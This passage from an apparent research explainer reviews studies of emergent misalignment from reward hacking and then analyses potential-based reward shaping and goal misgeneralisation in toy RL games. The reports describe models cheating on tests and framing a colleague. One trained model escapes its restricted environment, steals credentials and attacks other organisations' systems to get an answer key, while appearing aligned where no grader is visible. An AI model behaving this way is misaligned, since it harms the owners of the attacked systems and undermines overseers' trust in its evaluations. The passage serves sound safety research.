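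Another replication, by the UK AI Security Institute, had less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the tricks but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. The most misaligned of these runs had overall misbehaviour rates of only 4 to 6 per cent. In a few runs, however, models that had learned about the tricks from synthetic documents did much worse on one test, framing a colleague in up to 65 per cent of trials. According to Jose and Stastny, this replication also found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable.

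Models can also learn to cheat from examples. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that this happened when only 1 per cent of the sample answers contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model at Anthropic on 80 environments from the company's own training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to seek high scores in new situations. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests where it had no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself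 or sabotage research.

In the coding experiments, the main reward came from the tests that the models cheated on. An agent doesn't have to break any rule to benefit from a streak bonus that makes easy jobs more rewarding, so these experiments don't show that such a bonus would have the same wider effects.

### How far potential-based shaping protects

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is optimal if the designer handles episode endings correctly. It shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the shaped reward and the task reward rank all policies identically, which makes the pair unhackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term. Because the shift is equal, the gap between the two returns also cannot widen with a larger network or longer training.

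The correlation between shaped and task rewards on individual moves can be misleading. In the earlier corridor, let Φ(A) = 0.2 and Φ(B) = 0.9. Moving from A to B then earns a shaped reward of 0.61 and a task reward of 0, while stepping through the door earns a shaped reward of 0.1 and a task reward of 1. The correlation over these two moves is −1, yet shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* avoids this mistake by treating all rewards that differ only by a potential-based term as equivalent when it trains agents to cope with uncertain rewards.

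As in the boat race, potential-based shaping cannot fix a flawed task reward, so it would have left the incentive to cheat in the coding experiments unchanged.

Policy invariance also does not determine what a neural network does after training on a limited set of situations. In the chest game, a designer could set the potential to 0.1 for each key the agent holds. Without discounting, the agent would gain 0.1 for picking up a key and lose 0.1 when it used the key to open a chest or still held it at the end. This shaping would not change the best policy in any maze. But in training mazes with few keys, the agent would seldom have any left over, so it would have little chance to learn that surplus keys earn nothing. It might learn to seek keys even more strongly than an agent trained without shaping.

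On the other hand, a well-chosen potential could lead the agent to the intended behaviour before a worse habit forms. If agents learned to seek keys because keys gave more frequent feedback, a potential based on progress towards opening the next chest might remove that advantage. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's navigation experiments support part of this argument, since their shortest-path potential led agents to the opening in the lava more often. But their straight-line potential led more agents into the lava early in training, so a poor potential could also start a bad habit. They measured success on the kind of map used for training, so their results don't show how the agents would behave elsewhere.

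Langosco and colleagues did not test this argument, because they varied the training levels and not the reward. Researchers could test it directly in the same chest game by training three groups of agents in mazes where keys are scarce: one with no potential, one with a potential for keys, and one with a potential for progress towards chests. They could then compare how many surplus keys each group collects in mazes where keys are plentiful.

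Even a good potential cannot help an agent distinguish between goals that always coincide in training. When the coin is always at the end of the level, progress towards the coin and progress towards the end earn almost the same reward. If the coin were elsewhere in 2 per cent of levels, a potential based on distance to the coin would reward the two kinds of progress differently in those levels, and might help the agent learn more from them.
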